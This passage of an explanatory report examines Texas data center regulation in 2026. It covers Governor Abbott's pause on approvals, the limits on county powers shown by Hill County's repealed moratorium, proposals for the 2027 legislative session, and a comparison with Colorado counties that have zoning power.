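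His August 3 order, which delayed Batch Zero, required developers to disclose their tax breaks, power and water use, cooling, ownership and efforts to limit local effects. Hill County's checklist covers much of the same information. But the state can deny a grid connection to a developer who doesn't provide it, while Hill County can only withhold an agreement that the developer may not want.

Abbott's office defended the pause by saying that few companies had answered a state survey on water and power use. State regulators had notified 377 companies of the survey, and 28 responded, The Texas Tribune reported. President Trump criticized the pause, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), while opponents of data centers thought it did too little. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the pause "all hat and no cattle" without new laws.

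Miller's criticism was partly right, because the order did not cover data centers outside ERCOT's region, such as those in El Paso, or those that generate all their own power. The order could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). In Hill County, it could delay Project Aquila but not the Nexus campus, which is planned to operate off the grid.

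Belefanti (2026), in *Governor Greg Abbott halts data center permits, and local residents respond*, reported on September 22 that Abbott was ordering a halt to all data center permits until the audit was finished. If the halt includes state air permits, it could also affect campuses with their own gas plants.

Abbott's pause is consistent with Bettencourt's position, which was about whether counties have the power to stop construction. The state does have power over grid connections. But the governor had evidently come to share some of the concerns that led Hill County to act, including that nobody knew enough about the projects.

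### Hearings and the 2027 session

Hood County, Miller and many opponents of data centers wanted a special session so that lawmakers could act in 2026. Abbott would not commit to one (Towery, 2026, *Abbott Won’t Commit to Special Session on Data Centers*), and lawmakers held hearings instead.

At a June hearing of the House Natural Resources Committee, Representative Brad Buckley called the response to the state survey "pretty pathetic". In July, Public Utility Commission chair Thomas Gleeson asked the legislature to give the agency more authority over the industry. In August, Public Citizen (2026) urged the House State Affairs Committee to support a real moratorium, end the state sales tax exemption and let counties regulate data centers directly. It argued that counties would no longer need to use tax breaks as leverage, as Hill County had.

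Another House committee, by contrast, was considering further limits on local power. It scheduled a hearing on the Texas Regulatory Consistency Act for June 4, the day of Hill County's repeal. This 2023 law stops cities and counties from making their own rules in various fields that the state already regulates. The committee was to look for, among other things, local rules that conflict with the law and more areas where the state should be in charge.

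Lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on November 9, the first day of filing for the 2027 session, according to Ardary (2026), in *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*. It is unclear whether any of them would change county powers over data centers, and lawmakers can file many more. The proposals made during 2026 would lead to quite different laws:

| Proposal | Supporters | What it would mean for Hill County |
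| --- | --- | --- |
| Let counties regulate data centers | Public Citizen, several county officials | It could set its own limits on sites, noise or water |
| Ban data centers in rural neighborhoods | Abbott | The state would block some projects, depending on how it defined a neighborhood |
| Give state regulators more authority | Gleeson | Residents would take their concerns to Austin |
| Give companies remedies against counties that exceed their powers | Bettencourt and Patterson | Another moratorium could be riskier |

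Bettencourt and Patterson suggested the last of these, a new right to compensation, in their February letter and said the Senate committee would consider it if needed. RCM Hill's claims for money were much weaker than its claim that the pause was illegal, so such a right could make the next developer's threat of a large judgment more realistic.

Martinez reported in June that some state officials were interested in giving counties more authority over data centers. Morgan Hammer, a Hays County commissioner, suggested in February that counties form a coalition to ask for clearer powers over large water users. A coalition would probably have a better chance of getting those powers than counties passing separate resolutions. But Bettencourt's committee handles local government bills, so the coalition would have to persuade him or find a way to pass a bill without his support.

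### When a county has zoning power

A pause is more ordinary in Colorado, where counties can zone land outside cities. Larimer County extended its moratorium to August 25, 2026, so that staff could write land use rules for data centers. Boulder County (2026) stopped accepting data center planning applications for up to six months while it revised its land use code. Both counties were suspending an existing approval process of a kind Hill County did not have.

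Local governments with zoning power can still be sued over data center bans, but on different grounds. A cryptocurrency mining company sued over a ban in Hawkins, Tennessee, arguing that it violated the company's rights to due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. Those claims are about whether officials used their power fairly. RCM Hill also made due process claims, but it could first make the simpler argument that Hill County had no power to impose its moratorium.

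That argument would be much harder to make against a county with zoning. A developer would usually have to show that the pause was irrational, unfairly singled it out, or cost it so much that the county owed compensation. Landowners at Lake Tahoe made the compensation argument against an agency with clear planning powers and lost.

A county with zoning can also keep regulating data centers after a pause ends. Logan County, in northeastern Colorado, lifted its moratorium after adopting rules for data centers, battery storage and large solar farms, according to the Pagosa Daily Post's *How to View Denver’s Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*. County officials expect a proposal for a data center worth as much as $15 billion on land now used mostly for winter wheat. The developer will have to follow the new rules whether or not it wants a tax break.
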